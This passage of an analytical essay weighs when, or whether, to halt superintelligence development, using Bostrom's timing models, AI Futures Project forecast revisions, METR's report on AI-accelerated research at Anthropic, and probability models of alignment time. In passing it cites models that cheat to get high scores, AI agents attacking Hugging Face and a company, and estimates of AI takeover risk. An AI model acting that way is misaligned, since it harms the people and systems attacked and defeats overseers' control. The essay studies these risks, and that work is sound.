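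| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 95% | Risk at which to stop waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 31 years | 69% |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years | 19% |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years | 3% |

Most of the delays are short, but the acceptable risks are surprisingly high. If safety research reduced the risk by 10% a year, people should launch superintelligence once the chance that everyone would die had fallen to about 19%.

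These waits assume that a year of life in the distant future matters as much as a year now. If people discount the future by 3% a year, someone who starts from a 95% risk and expects it to fall by 1% a year should wait 93 years instead of 31. If the risk doesn't fall at all, anyone who puts it at 50% or more should never launch. The institute's leaders believe the risk is very high and progress on alignment is slow, so under this version of the model they should halt for generations. However, the figures are sensitive to assumptions such as how good life after superintelligence would be. If it were twice as good as life now, the 93-year wait would fall to 44 years.

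Bostrom also seems to overstate how many people would die during a short delay. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is some 0.75% of the world's population, while his model has 2.5% dying every year from the start. The constant rate gives the right average lifespan, but it puts too many of the deaths in the early years. With realistic death rates, the 9.4-year wait in the table would be between 15 and 20 years. Over 600 million people would still die during a ten-year delay, but those deaths count against a halt only if a superintelligence would have arrived safely and prevented them.

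The choice of whose interests count matters at least as much as the forecasts. Suppose researchers need fifty years to bring the risk down from 95% to 5%. On Bostrom's undiscounted model, people should launch after about twenty years, at a risk of 29%. If they cared only about humanity's long-term survival, and other disasters threatened it with a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, they should wait nearly seventy years, until the risk was below 2%. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) also frames the problem in terms of humanity's survival. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble, but that is still far below 29%.

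A commenter on Bostrom's paper objected that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom told another critic that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole of ethics and only wanted to work out what one part of ethics implies. In *full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström called the case for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. Bostrom thinks older people generally have the most to gain from an early launch, but this depends on how likely they think it is to kill them.

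Bostrom's more elaborate model separates the years before AGI from a deliberate pause afterwards. He assumes that safety research speeds up greatly once researchers can study the real system, so that the risk falls by about half in the first 1.3 years. For someone who puts today's risk at 95% and expects it to fall by 5% a year until AGI arrives, the best pause is 6.3 years if AGI arrives immediately, 5 years if it is five years away, and 1.3 years if it is ten or twenty years away. A longer timeline therefore makes a long pause less necessary, provided that researchers use the time.

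When Bostrom also lets people choose the date of AGI, he often finds that they should hurry. If AGI is ten years away and today's risk is 50%, they should build it at once and launch it 1.3 years later. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth", though he says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. The advice depends on the burst of safety progress after AGI, for which there is little direct evidence. It also requires somebody to be able to pause between building AGI and launching it. Bostrom says the leading company is only a few months ahead of its rivals, so even a 1.3-year pause would probably need governments to impose it or companies to agree on it.

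He worries that attempts to stop could backfire. If governments paused too early, people might decide the pause had been pointless and refuse another when it mattered. Work could move into secret or military projects, or computing power could build up during the pause. A global ban with good inspections would avoid some of these problems, but it would be more likely to become permanent. The institute's treaty includes inspections, which help with secret projects, and says what would have to change before work resumed. But people who had enforced a ban for thirty years might never agree that those conditions had been met.

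People might also lose less by waiting. If ordinary medicine could slow ageing, they could wait much longer for a safe superintelligence and still live to see it. Bostrom thinks this is more plausible if AGI is several decades away.

### Research first

Someone who expects decades of warning could spend them on slow, fundamental work and put off the question of stopping. An alignment researcher made the case for such work in 2023, while believing that nobody had a workable idea for aligning AGI and that everyone would die if it came within five years. The researcher thought AGI probably still needed several deep new ideas, each building on the last, which companies couldn't get just by adding chips or staff. Many people thought AGI was near because they could see no remaining obstacle, but the researcher argued that this was not a good enough reason, just as failing to see why a bridge would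 fall doesn't mean it will stand.

The researcher held this view of AGI only tentatively, and three years of rapid progress have made it harder to hold. But the accompanying argument about funding requires only a reasonable chance that AGI is decades away. Suppose every funder correctly believes there is a 70% chance of AGI within ten years and a 30% chance that it takes longer. If each funder pays for its top-ranked projects, all the money goes to projects that help within ten years, and nobody prepares for longer timelines. Researchers then stop proposing slow projects because they don't expect anyone to pay for them, and funders see no good ones to support.

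Longer timelines are an argument for doing more research, but they don't show that a halt would be premature. The 2023 essay lists moratoriums on capability research among the standard measures and adds slower projects to them. Preferring research to a halt also requires believing that enough people will do the research and that it will succeed before superintelligence arrives. The institute can reply that its own attempt at new foundations largely failed. That attempt was small, so it is weak evidence of what thirty years of serious funding could achieve, though nobody has yet promised that funding.

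Research-first advocates and Bostrom also disagree about when safety research is most productive. If he is right that it goes fastest once AGI exists, decades of theory beforehand will achieve relatively little, and hurrying towards AGI makes some sense. If alignment depends on a long series of ideas that researchers must find one after another, a pause of 1.3 years after AGI would be far too short. People who believe that have good reason to start the research now, and they may also need a much longer halt than Bostrom's if the research is unfinished when AGI arrives.

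## How forecasts moved in 2025 and 2026, and whether recommendations followed

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, moved its forecasts later during 2025 and then sharply earlier during 2026. This allows a rough test of how much the case for stopping AI depends on short timelines. Advocates who relied on short timelines should have softened their recommendations in 2025 and hardened them in 2026.

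### What the dates refer to

Many apparent changes in forecasts come from comparing the date of one milestone with the date of another. The group forecasts three milestones on the way to superintelligence:

- **Automated coder:** AI good enough that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.
- **Superhuman AI researcher:** AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.
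- **AGI:** AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. (The group also calls this top-expert-dominating AI.)

Forecast dates for different milestones don't have to move together. In January 2026, Lifland expected an automated coder about a year and a half later than the group's computer model predicted, but AGI about a year and a half earlier. He thought the model's takeoff was too slow because it left out the automation of chip production and the wider economy.

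### The dates move back

Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 from late 2022 until January 2025. He moved it to 2028 in February 2025, two months before AI 2027 came out, mainly because Lifland and another forecaster persuaded him that AI would still have several gaps to close after it mastered the benchmarks. Scott Alexander explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the team kept the scenario in 2027 because Kokotajlo still considered it the most likely year, and because it would have been "annoying to change". Alexander suggested reading it as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning about four-fifths of plausible futures would be slower.

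The dates in this table up to January 2026 come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). The April 2026 dates are calculated from the group's later statement that its medians had moved about a year and a half earlier.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Years away | Lifland's median for AGI | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
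| April 2025 | 2028 | 3 | 2031 | 6 |
| Summer 2025 | End of 2029 | 4 | 2033 | 8 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | 5 | January 2035 | 9 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | 3 | About mid-2033 | 7 |

At the end of December 2025 the group published a new forecasting model, and several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had postponed the end of humanity. They gave about 2034 as the new date for superintelligence, an apparent delay of seven years. The group replied that the newspapers had compared the year it previously considered most likely with the new model's output, and had mistaken Lifland's settings, the website's default, for Kokotajlo's. Since the scenario's publication, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI had moved back by about two and a half years and Lifland's by about three and a half.

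The group's median forecast had moved two or three years later, which was still a real change. But it also listed what it had believed in April 2025 and still believed, including that superintelligence might come soon and that people should prepare for it.

### The dates come closer

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) estimated that progress on the AI 2027 scenario's measurable predictions for 2025 was about 65% as fast as predicted. Grouping the predictions by category gives 58–66%, while treating each prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. At 65%, the takeoff that AI 2027 places within 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. By July, with more data, Lifland and Kokotajlo put the pace nearer 75%, and in August the group gave a range of 70–90%.

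Meanwhile, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The forecasts moved mainly because coding agents had improved faster over the previous few months than either had expected.

Much of that revision relied on measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. METR estimates how long skilled people would need for a set of tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 50% or 80% of the time. The results are good evidence of how quickly AI is improving at such tasks. Kokotajlo had thought this length was doubling every 5.5 months, and now thought it was every four. If an automated coder were ten doublings away, the faster rate would bring it forward by 15 months.

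METR's measurements can't show how long a task AI must manage before it can replace a company's engineers. Kokotajlo had assumed it must complete tasks that take a human three years, with an 80% success rate, but in April he cut this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If task length doubles every four months, this change alone brings the automated coder about six months closer. METR also considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours with its current tasks, so forecasters have to extend the trend far beyond anything METR has tested.

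In August the group added two other methods, partly because it wasn't clear what task length, if any, an AI would have to handle to count as an automated coder. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue, and the other how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo guessed that AI currently doubled programmers' speed, that the gain over normal speed doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a twentyfold speedup. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. That leads to spring 2028, close to his April median. He was struck that all three methods agreed, but he had chosen the inputs to all of them, so the agreement is only modest evidence.

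The forecasts hardly changed that month, but the group clarified that from then on they would be conditional on development going as fast as was technically feasible. The group may have allowed for government action in some earlier forecasts, so a small difference between a number from 2025 and one from late 2026 might partly reflect this change in assumptions.

### The November forecasts

The group's largest revision followed a METR report on Anthropic. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they found that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had been improving on benchmarks at about 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The company had made about as much progress in one year as in the previous two. METR was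 confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the cause and thought AI accounted for most of the acceleration.

Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that if progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, and AI accounts for about 80% of the extra 0.9, then AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. That would put AI's contribution five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive in the group, had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November.

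All the forecasters now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. In August, Kokotajlo had given even odds that one would arrive before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030. Their estimates of the chance of AGI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. They did not forecast a particular month for superintelligence, but one simple model they cited predicts it in about a year if AI can keep improving itself through software alone.

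Their methods gave dates for the superhuman AI researcher from February 2027 to mid-2028, but several relied on data from Anthropic, so they are not independent. The earliest date came from running the group's existing model and keeping only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate. The model had given such a speedup a very low probability, so this method relies on the model's rarest outcomes just after it had made a large error. The group published quickly and said there might be mistakes, but doubted that these would overturn its main conclusions.

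METR's evidence is also hard to check. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted information could help its competitors. Anthropic employees reported being about twelve times as productive with its best internal model, but the company's progress only doubled. The employees may have overestimated how much the model helped them, or other things, such as computing power, may limit progress. Either would be a reason not to extrapolate from productivity alone.

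OpenAI found only a small increase in its own rate of progress on a measure similar to METR's main one, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The difference may be because Anthropic is ahead in using AI for research, or because METR's result is partly specific to its index and the year it covers. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Zvi thought a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 slightly less likely than not and worried that some people were overreacting. He had expected something like METR's result because the companies had been saying as much for months. But Greenblatt, a co-author of Plan A, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, Zvi noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

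### Forecasters who expect a longer wait

Groups of forecasters disagree by much more than the AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts on when AGI would arrive. The median expert said 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an exceptional record of predicting events) said 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The panel gave that a median chance of 80%, so the experts' unconditional chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 40%.

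The institute defines AGI as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The AI Futures Project's definition is about as strict, so differing definitions explain little of the nearly two-decade gap that spring between the panel's forecast and Kokotajlo's or Lifland's. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

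In late July 2026, the median forecasts on the forecasting site Metaculus were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the first general AI system, which has a stricter definition. The 2032 date is close to Lifland's AGI median in April and about 17 years before the expert panel's. Both the panel and the Metaculus forecasters answered before METR's November report, so they may have shortened their forecasts since.

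If alignment needs ten years of work, the panel's median leaves more than a decade to spare, and Kokotajlo's leaves too little.

### What people recommended

The table sets out what the main groups wanted while the AI Futures Project's dates were moving back and while they were coming closer.

| Group | April 2025 to January 2026 | April to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | A treaty to shut down all research that could produce superintelligence | Soares still thought that probably nobody should build superintelligence with anything like modern methods, though trying Plan A might be useful |
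| AI Futures Project | No policy in AI 2027, and advice to prepare for an early arrival | July: a verified American–Chinese slowdown. August: regulation to slow American companies. November: an industry-wide pause, then an international agreement |
| Heads of AI companies | Continue development; Altman's stated aim was superintelligence | September: Amodei asked for a slower pace and Altman agreed. November: Amodei asked for a 60–90 day wait before companies use new models in research, and rejected a pause |
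| Sceptics (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Build resilience and avoid drastic measures | Narayanan wanted people to stay involved in AI research, and favoured regulating research that AI does alone |

The AI Futures Project is the clearest case of a recommendation following a forecast. Lifland and colleagues wrote that if a superhuman AI researcher is coming in 2027, it is extremely urgent to pause or substantially slow frontier development. They don't think companies are on track to align such a system, and they expect that China could probably steal the recipe for training it. There would be too little time to develop the monitoring that Plan A needs, so the companies would have to pause first. The new forecast made the recommendation more urgent and changed the order of its steps, but the group still wanted an international agreement to delay superintelligence.

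The earlier lengthening of timelines is a poorer test of whether the group's recommendations follow its forecasts, because the group had no policy to soften at the time. AI 2027 was "not a recommendation or exhortation", and Plan A appeared only after the forecast dates had started to move closer.

MIRI campaigned throughout this period. Yudkowsky and Soares published their book in September 2025, after Lifland moved his forecast to 2033 and before he moved it to 2035, and they asked for a complete shutdown. Their argument names no date, so a three-year delay should make almost no difference to them.

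Some people without a campaign behind them responded more directly. One was the commenter on chip controls, who gave up a patient plan for a faster one when their forecast shortened. Paul Christiano, who helped invent one of the main methods for training chatbots and now sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation, said developers should probably slow down now. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, said he expected much faster progress within a year or two, and put the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. His case also rested on models that cheat to get high scores and on the attack on Hugging Face.

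The heads of AI companies predicted short timelines long before any of them asked for a slowdown. When AI 2027 appeared, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. Anthropic had forecast "powerful AI" by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave this about a 6% chance. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, didn't ask for a slowdown until September 2026, after a summer of faster progress and the attack on Hugging Face. Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI supported his call, while Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, opposed it.

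METR's report then gave Anthropic and the AI Futures Project much the same evidence, although Anthropic also saw the parts that weren't public. The AI Futures Project asked for a pause, but Amodei rejected one. The forecast alone can't explain why they responded differently. Amodei was worried about authoritarian states, and his company also had a commercial interest in continuing. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reported that it was preparing to sell shares to the public that month.

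Kokotajlo's career also suggests that a forecast alone doesn't determine what to do. He joined OpenAI in 2022, when his median for AGI was 2029 or earlier, and worked on forecasting and on testing for dangerous capabilities. In April 2026 his median was again about 2029, but three months later he published a plan to delay superintelligence by a decade. By then 2029 was much closer, which may explain some of the difference. He had also lost trust in OpenAI, and resigned in 2024 because he thought it was pursuing profit and power, according to the Turkish newspaper Sözcü's account of an interview with him, *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı*.

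### Why the test is weak

A change of a few years in A should reverse someone's view only if their estimate of N falls within that range. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was about three years away in April 2025 and five years away in January 2026. In November the group put the chance of AGI within about a year at roughly even. Someone who thinks alignment needs ten years would have been short of time on all three dates, while someone who thinks it needs four would have been short in April 2025, had a year to spare in January 2026, and been short again by November. On Kokotajlo's figures, only people with an N between about three and five years should have stopped wanting a halt and then started again. On Lifland's, the range is about six to nine years. Most people who campaign for a halt probably think alignment needs longer than that.

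Even they might have felt slightly less urgency in January 2026, and outsiders would have had trouble noticing. People who become less worried often just write less, while people who become more worried give lectures and publish posts. The public record therefore probably contains more examples of views hardening than softening, even if both were equally common.

As forecasts shifted during the summer and autumn of 2026, AI agents attacked a real company, OpenAI paused some of its training, Trump promised not to put brakes on AI, and the largest developers signed a voluntary agreement. Any of these events could have made a halt seem more or less necessary or achievable without changing anyone's forecast. Mother Jones describes the people who worry most about AI as a small group with close ties to one another (Christiano is married to Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR). Several of them became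 alarmed in the same fortnight, and they may have been reacting to one another as well as to the same report.

MIRI's unchanged recommendation is hard to interpret for a different reason. It would stay the same if the argument for it didn't depend on dates, but also if its advocates had no intention of revising it. Their response to evidence about N would better distinguish the two. Anthropic's automated researchers made progress on ten known alignment failures in August 2026, which is at least some reason to think that parts of the work will go faster than MIRI expected. An advocate of a halt who is following the evidence should be able to say how much this shortens their estimate of N, or why it doesn't.

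The sceptics Narayanan and Kapoor refuse to react to any single model, which protects them from overreacting but would also make them slow to notice if they were wrong. METR's findings at Anthropic are early evidence of the recursive self-improvement that Narayanan said could break his pattern, and OpenAI's smaller figure is evidence against it. If more companies published comparable measurements, Narayanan and the AI Futures Project would have specific results to disagree about, and one of them might have to change their forecast.

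## How much extra years would raise the chance of success

Forecasters have moved their expected dates for superintelligence earlier or later by a few years, and supporters of a treaty hope to add ten years or more. How much either change would affect the chance of success depends on how long alignment takes. A simple probability model can show how the time available and the time needed interact. Its inputs are illustrative and are not anyone's estimates.

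### The chance that alignment finishes first

The model treats the time needed (N) and the time available (A) as lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. This suits durations, which can't be negative and which people tend to misjudge by multiples. The medians are *m*ₙ for N and *m*ₐ for A. The log standard deviation, which sets the spread, is 1.2 for N and 0.9 for A, since people know even less about N than about A. With a log standard deviation of 1.2, the true value has about a two in three chance of lying within a factor of 3.3 of the median, so a median of five years means roughly 1.5 to 17 years.

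If the two durations are independent, the chance that researchers finish in time is

Φ(ln(*m*ₐ/*m*ₙ)/1.5)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and Φ(*z*) is the chance that a random draw from a standard bell curve falls below *z*. The 1.5 is the combined spread, the square root of 1.2² + 0.9². For example, if the median arrival is 15 years away and the median need is five years, the ratio is 3. Its logarithm is 1.10, dividing by 1.5 gives 0.73, and Φ(0.73) is 77%.

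| Median time needed | Median arrival in 4 years | In 15 years | In 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 44% | 77% | 88% |
| 30 years | 9% | 32% | 50% |
| 300 years | 0.2% | 2% | 6% |

Extra years raise the chance of success most when alignment is moderately hard. Moving the median arrival of superintelligence from 4 years away to 30 helps most if the median time needed is about 11 years, when the chance of finishing in time rises from 25% to 75%. If researchers needed only about six months, the chance would start at 92% and could rise by at most eight percentage points. If they needed about 300 years, the 26 extra years would add six points.

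The assumption that N and A are independent is doubtful, because AI that speeds up research would shorten both. If their logarithms had a correlation of 0.5, the chance of finishing a 30-year job with arrival in 4 years would fall from 9% to 3%, because a short N would usually come with a short A. The chance of finishing a five-year job with arrival in 30 years would rise from 88% to 95%. The model also counts unfinished research as a complete failure, although a partial solution might still make disaster less likely.

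### How long a delay would give 90% confidence

With a spread of 1.2, a government that wanted to be 90% sure of finishing would have to allow for an N of 4.66 times the median. That means 23 years of work if the median is five years, and 140 if it is 30. The required delay is that number of years minus the years until superintelligence would have arrived anyway, assuming the arrival date is known.

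| Median time needed | Work for 90% confidence | Delay if arrival is in year 4 | In year 15 | In year 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 23 years | 19 years | 8 years | None |
| 30 years | 140 years | 136 years | 125 years | 110 years |
| 300 years | 1,400 years | 1,390 years | 1,380 years | 1,370 years |

If the median time needed is five years, moving the arrival of superintelligence from year 4 to year 15 cuts the required delay from 19 years to 8, which might make an otherwise implausible treaty plausible. If the median is 30 years, the same change cuts the delay from 136 years to 125, and a government that can't maintain a treaty for 136 years probably can't maintain one for 125.

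A halt that ends when the research is done would often be much shorter than the table suggests. With a median need of five years and arrival in year 4, there is a 43% chance that researchers would finish without any delay, and a 50% chance that one extra year would be enough. The full 19 years would be needed only in bad cases. Governments would still have to be able to keep the halt in place that long, and on Lifland's estimate of how quickly a deal would decay, it would have less than a one-in-five chance of lasting 19 years.

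Research into how hard the problem is could also shorten the halt. If it cut the spread of N from 1.2 to 0.6 without changing the five-year median, reaching 90% confidence would take 11 years of work instead of 23.

The 90% target is debatable. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, warns against demanding something like a formal proof before lifting a restriction, because each year of delay also exposes people to pandemics, war and ordinary death. He puts an individual's background risk of death at about 0.75% a year, and the risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI at about 0.1% a year. He concludes that another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. He thinks this should be easy to achieve for years, though maybe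 not for decades.

### Months, years and a decade

Most of the delays under discussion are much shorter than 19 years. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorts plans by the time they would gain for safety work. An international agreement might gain ten years, an American government effort one to three years, and a leading company using up its own lead two to nine months. The table applies the top of each range to a superintelligence due in exactly four years. (Without a delay the chances differ a little from those in the first table, because there A is uncertain and might turn out to be long.)

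| Delay | Median need 5 years | 30 years | 300 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 5% | 0.02% |
| 9 months | 48% | 6% | 0.03% |
| 3 years | 61% | 11% | 0.09% |
| 10 years | 80% | 26% | 0.5% |

A ten-year delay raises the chance of success by 38 percentage points if the median time needed for alignment is five years, and by 22 points if it is 30 years. If superintelligence weren't due until year 15, the same delay would add only 9 and 16 points, respectively. Short timelines therefore make a decade of delay more valuable, and they matter more to someone who expects alignment to take about five years than to someone who expects it to take about 30.

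If the median need is 300 years, ten years of delay reduce the risk by only 0.05 percentage points a year, which fails Carlsmith's test. But the test is too strict for people this pessimistic. Pandemics and wars during a delay can only destroy a good future that would otherwise have happened, so the background risk should be multiplied by the chance that the launch would have succeeded. If that chance is half a percent, even the 0.75% background risk lowers the chance of a good future by about 0.004 points a year, so the delay is still worthwhile. A very pessimistic person can therefore consistently support a ten-year halt while expecting that it will almost certainly fail. They would need to explain why such a halt is a better use of political effort than anything else.

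### Research that more people can't speed up

These figures assume that every year of research is worth the same. Soares argued in his 2022 post *A note about differential technological development* that years matter more than the amount of labour done in them. He was answering researchers who defend their work on making AI more capable by saying that it helps alignment even more.

He gave an example in which alignment needs 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into separate projects that 180 people could finish in five years. The other 100 consist of four parts that take 25 years each, however many people work on them. If AGI is 26 years away, a discovery that brings it forward by two years is fatal because it leaves only 24 years for the 25-year parts, even if the discovery also gives researchers all 900 person-years of the divisible work.

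In this example, 36 competent researchers could do all the divisible work in 25 years, and adding more would not shorten the project. Soares also suggests more realistic figures, in which a tenth of the people do the job correctly half the time. Up to 720 people could then usefully contribute, but the project would still take 25 years.

He expected such long parts because of the history of science. Einstein's general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry seemed to him to have needed one person to rethink the basic concepts for years. Fields also often build on subtly mistaken ideas until a new generation knows the subject well enough to see the confusion and is young enough to replace the ideas. If alignment needs three rounds of this, even a huge field couldn't finish in five years. He thought 25 years was fast for such work. But he expected that many people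 could study the behaviour of existing AI systems at the same time.

One person replied that all his examples came from mathematics and theory, perhaps the hardest work to divide among many people, and that engineering is much easier to divide, as rapid technical progress in wartime shows. Someone else answered that alignment isn't yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows what a solution would involve even in principle, but that large numbers of engineers could work on it together once a framework exists. The two replies are compatible, and they narrow the disagreement to whether alignment still needs a new framework or only improvements to existing methods.

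Capability research might have slow, sequential parts too. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* considers limits on how many simulated researchers could work usefully at once. A mild limit would slow an intelligence explosion, and a severe one would prevent it. If such limits applied equally to alignment and capability research, they would lengthen A as well as N. Soares's argument therefore depends on alignment being more sequential than capability research. That seems plausible if companies can reach superintelligence mainly by enlarging and adjusting present systems, but less so if superintelligence also requires deep ideas that build on one another.

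Sequential research that would take people 25 years might also take fewer calendar years if it were done by minds that thought ten times faster, though adding more people wouldn't shorten it. This is why some people hope for uploads, and part of why others rely on AI labour. Epoch AI adds that AIs doing research might improve their judgement much faster than people can. Biological enhancement would help less because, as Carlsmith points out, enhanced people would still do the research at the speed of a human brain. Uploads could work faster, but he thinks trustworthy ones are still far off, and cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on developing them.

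### What the early years are worth

Soares wants as many years as possible because he thinks the crucial work is slow theoretical work that people can do now. Many other researchers think the crucial work is experimental and needs AI systems similar to the dangerous ones. If they are right, an extra year that comes long before such systems exist would help little.

Some advances in understanding had to wait for better models. One of the replies to Soares points out that people can't make sense of the filters that small image-recognition networks learn from handwritten digits, but can mostly interpret those that much larger networks learn from photographs. *No, alignment isn't solved*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, describes a newer kind of experiment in which researchers deliberately produce misalignment in a real model and test ways of removing it. Evan Hubinger, who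 leads a team at Anthropic that looks for weaknesses in its alignment work, values such models because "they give us a testing ground for iteration". Similar experiments on the models of 2015 would have been of little use, since those models had little resembling goals.

One researcher guessed that the risk of an AI takeover would fall from 50% to 5% if people did a very good job on a huge amount of ordinary machine learning research at the right time. The researcher thought much of that research would be far easier once powerful AI systems were available for experiments. If this is right, people could do most of the needed work in a few years at the end, when such systems exist.

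Extra years help much less in the model if early research counts for less than late research. Suppose useful systems exist only for the last three years before superintelligence, and each earlier year of research counts for a fifth as much. Researchers then get the equivalent of 3.2 full years if superintelligence arrives in year 4, and 5.4 if it arrives in year 15. With a median need of five full years, the later arrival raises the chance of finishing from 35% to 53%. If all years counted equally, it would raise the chance from 43% to 82%, more than twice the gain. A ten-year pause would add the equivalent of ten full years if it came once useful systems existed, and two if it came earlier.

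But a fifth is a guess, and the early years may be worth more. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* assumes a burst of safety progress after AGI that lasts little more than a year. Then the easy problems run out, and progress falls back to about its rate before AGI for several more years before becoming very slow. So even in this model, a year of research before AGI achieves about as much as the third year after it.

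The number of late years depends on how long the takeoff lasts, which could be anywhere from days to decades in the scenarios Cotton-Barratt and Ord describe for the Future of Humanity Institute.

Soares expects a handful of years at best. He imagines a conscientious capability researcher who promises to pause just before superintelligence, when there will be a real system to study, more money and more interest from talented people. He replies that several groups will probably make the key discoveries at about the same time, that the field tends to publish its insights before it learns to keep them secret, that its security is poor, and that others will talk themselves into going ahead. This reply is strong against a plan that relies on one company's restraint, but weaker against a treaty, which might provide extra years late in development, when the best experiments are possible.

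Another person replying to Soares considered the period between people understanding the basic shape of a future AGI and that AGI becoming strongly superhuman, and guessed that each doubling of this period might be worth 0.5–1% of the value of the future. Going from two years to sixteen is three doublings, or 1.5–3%, which is far less than the model suggests for a ten-year delay to a moderately hard problem. Someone else thought the period would probably be negative, because people would build superintelligence before they understood what it consisted of. They would then have no late years in which to study a system they understood.

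A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A argued the opposite, that years gained now would be as useful as any others. In this person's view, the most promising researchers are a few theorists who have almost no use for computing power and won't need it for a few decades, so a halt that removed most of the world's chips would do little harm to alignment research. The commenter put the probability that humanity would lose control of its future at 98% if companies carried on as they are, and so wanted delay even without a particular plan for using it.

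### What happened to the institute's theory programme

The best available evidence on early theoretical work is MIRI's search for new foundations for AI, which MIRI judged in 2020 to have largely failed.

People who value late years can say that this is what theory without feedback produces. The institute's researchers had no dangerous system to study and no experiment that could show them they were wrong. One person who replied to Soares thought that humans are generally bad at reasoning from first principles and would have to experiment in the end. The timing of the field's progress also fits this view. *How hard a problem is alignment* (2026), an essay that surveys the progress, finds that much of it came in the previous four or five years, when researchers turned to large language models. However, the field also grew quickly in those years, so extra people might explain more of the progress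 than better models do.

On Soares's view of science, going three or four years without a breakthrough is unremarkable. In his simplified example, the shortest possible chain of research takes about eight times as long. The programme was also small, since the whole institute spent less than $10 million a year.

The failure is probably only weak evidence that theory of this kind can't work. Suppose someone gave even odds that it could eventually work, and thought a small team had a 20% chance of a visible breakthrough by 2020 if it could and no chance if it couldn't. Seeing no breakthrough should lower their odds only from 50% to 44%. The institute's own researchers learned more, because they saw in detail how their ideas failed, and they stopped. But they couldn't tell why the programme had failed, and each possible explanation implies something different about what another thirty years would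 achieve.

### Published estimates of the time needed

There are few published estimates of how long alignment would take. Forecasters have put much more effort into predicting when advanced AI will arrive. *How do AI timelines affect existential risk* describes the work of Ajeya Cotra, who estimated the computing power that transformative AI would need by comparison with biology, then extrapolated past progress to estimate a date. There seems to be no comparably detailed model of the time alignment needs, and no forecasting question about it with nearly as many participants as questions about AGI.

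Part of the reason is that people have not agreed on what finishing alignment would mean. One defender of the institute's approach distinguished an easier goal from a harder one. The easier goal is to make an AGI carry out a single, limited task without killing anyone, such as building two strawberries that are identical down to their cells. The harder goal is to make an AI that could be trusted to act on humanity's values without limit. The defender expected the easier goal to be enough to avert extinction if people used it well, and thought the harder one would need decades of experience with working AGI. Two people could therefore agree on every technical fact and still estimate N as 15 years and 60 years. A forecasting question would also need a way to tell when alignment was finished, and researchers have no test that shows an AI is aligned.

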